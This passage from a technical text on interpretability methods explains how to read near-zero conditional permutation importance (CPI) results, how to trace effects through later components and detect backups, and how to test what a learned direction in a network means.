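With 1,000 tweets per sample, even 20 separate tests gave no sign that any information remained, but at least half of the tests with 5,000 tweets detected it. The erasure removed most of the dependence, but not all of it. This was a test of ordinary independence, with no reduced set and no predictor, so the sample sizes don't carry over to CPI. But a CPI test can also miss a real dependence when the sample is too small.

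The upper limit of a confidence interval is more informative than a non-significant p-value. Suppose the average loss difference over 400 examples is 0.003, with a standard error of 0.005. The two-sided 95% interval is about −0.007 to 0.013. If the researcher decided in advance that a CPI below 0.02 would be too small to matter, this is good evidence that the feature's benefit is negligible. If the threshold was 0.01, the result is inconclusive.

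Even a precise estimate near zero has several possible explanations besides the network ignoring the feature.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Other features contain the same information | A small remaining variance v, and a larger CPI for the group |
| The network uses the feature harmfully | An average clearly below zero, which a one-sided test ignores |
| Helpful and harmful uses cancel | Large loss differences in both directions |
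| The loss doesn't register the effect | A change in the output probabilities without a change in the loss |
| Later components cancel each other | No change in the output until the researcher freezes one of them |
| The replacement is nearly a copy | A high correlation with the original, given the reduced set |

Eftekharizadeh's results include an extreme case of a measure missing an effect. The study scored both next-token probabilities and the text of the explanations that the models wrote. In Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 text scores in one run were exactly zero, because the edit was rarely large enough to change the most likely token. The probabilities did change significantly. A CPI test that counts misclassifications would also miss changes in probability too small to alter the predicted class, whereas cross-entropy would register them.

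Eftekharizadeh takes a failed test to show only that the claim is "not established" for one intervention, site and measure. This is the right default for CPI too. A stronger negative conclusion requires a narrow confidence interval, a reasonably large v, and a statement of the reduced set and loss it applies to.

### Follow-up interventions

To find out which later components carry an effect, the researcher can replace the target feature again while freezing one later component at its original output. The effect on the output shrinks if some of it passed through that component, and grows if the component was counteracting it. In the example with weights of 1 and −0.6, freezing the second component raises the output-design CPI from 0.32 to 2. Because the frozen component no longer matches the rest of the network, this experiment is better for tracing the effect's route than for measuring the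 feature's usefulness.

Detecting backups requires four runs for each pair of components a and b: one with both intact, one with each replaced separately, and one with both replaced. The interaction is

L(both) − L(a only) − L(b only) + L(neither)

where L is the average loss. A positive interaction means that losing both components is worse than the sum of the separate losses, as one would expect if each can stand in for the other. For larger sets, the method of Gong and colleagues avoids testing every combination, by removing the known components together and looking for others whose effects grow.

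For a learned direction, the researcher should also swap in the complete activations at the same site. If the direction changes the output but the complete activations don't, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend against treating the result as evidence that the network uses the site. In an MLP layer, another check that takes little compute is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output.

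Testing what a direction means requires inputs that differ in only one respect. Tanyel and Ayvaz had pairs such as "senators" and "minister", which differ in both the noun and its number, so they built new pairs that changed only one of the two. Changing only the noun had no effect on average, while the learned direction's excess persisted in pairs that changed only the number. Even these pairs couldn't separate the idea of plurality from the plural form of the word. For sentiment, a researcher could compare "good" with "not good" and "bad" with "not bad", and check that the value along u depends on the meaning of the whole phrase rather than the adjective alone. Setting the value directly should then change the output as the label implies, including in tasks other than classifying reviews.

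To test whether the effect holds on other data, the researcher should keep the same direction and network but fit a new replacement model, because the relationship between u and the rest of the layer may have changed. Running both the output and frozen-network designs helps explain any difference between the datasets. In the linear case, the output CPI divided by 2v is w², which depends only on the network. If this ratio is the same for film reviews and restaurant reviews but the frozen-network CPI is positive for one and negative for the other, the network uses the feature the same way in both, but the feature relates differently to the correct answer.
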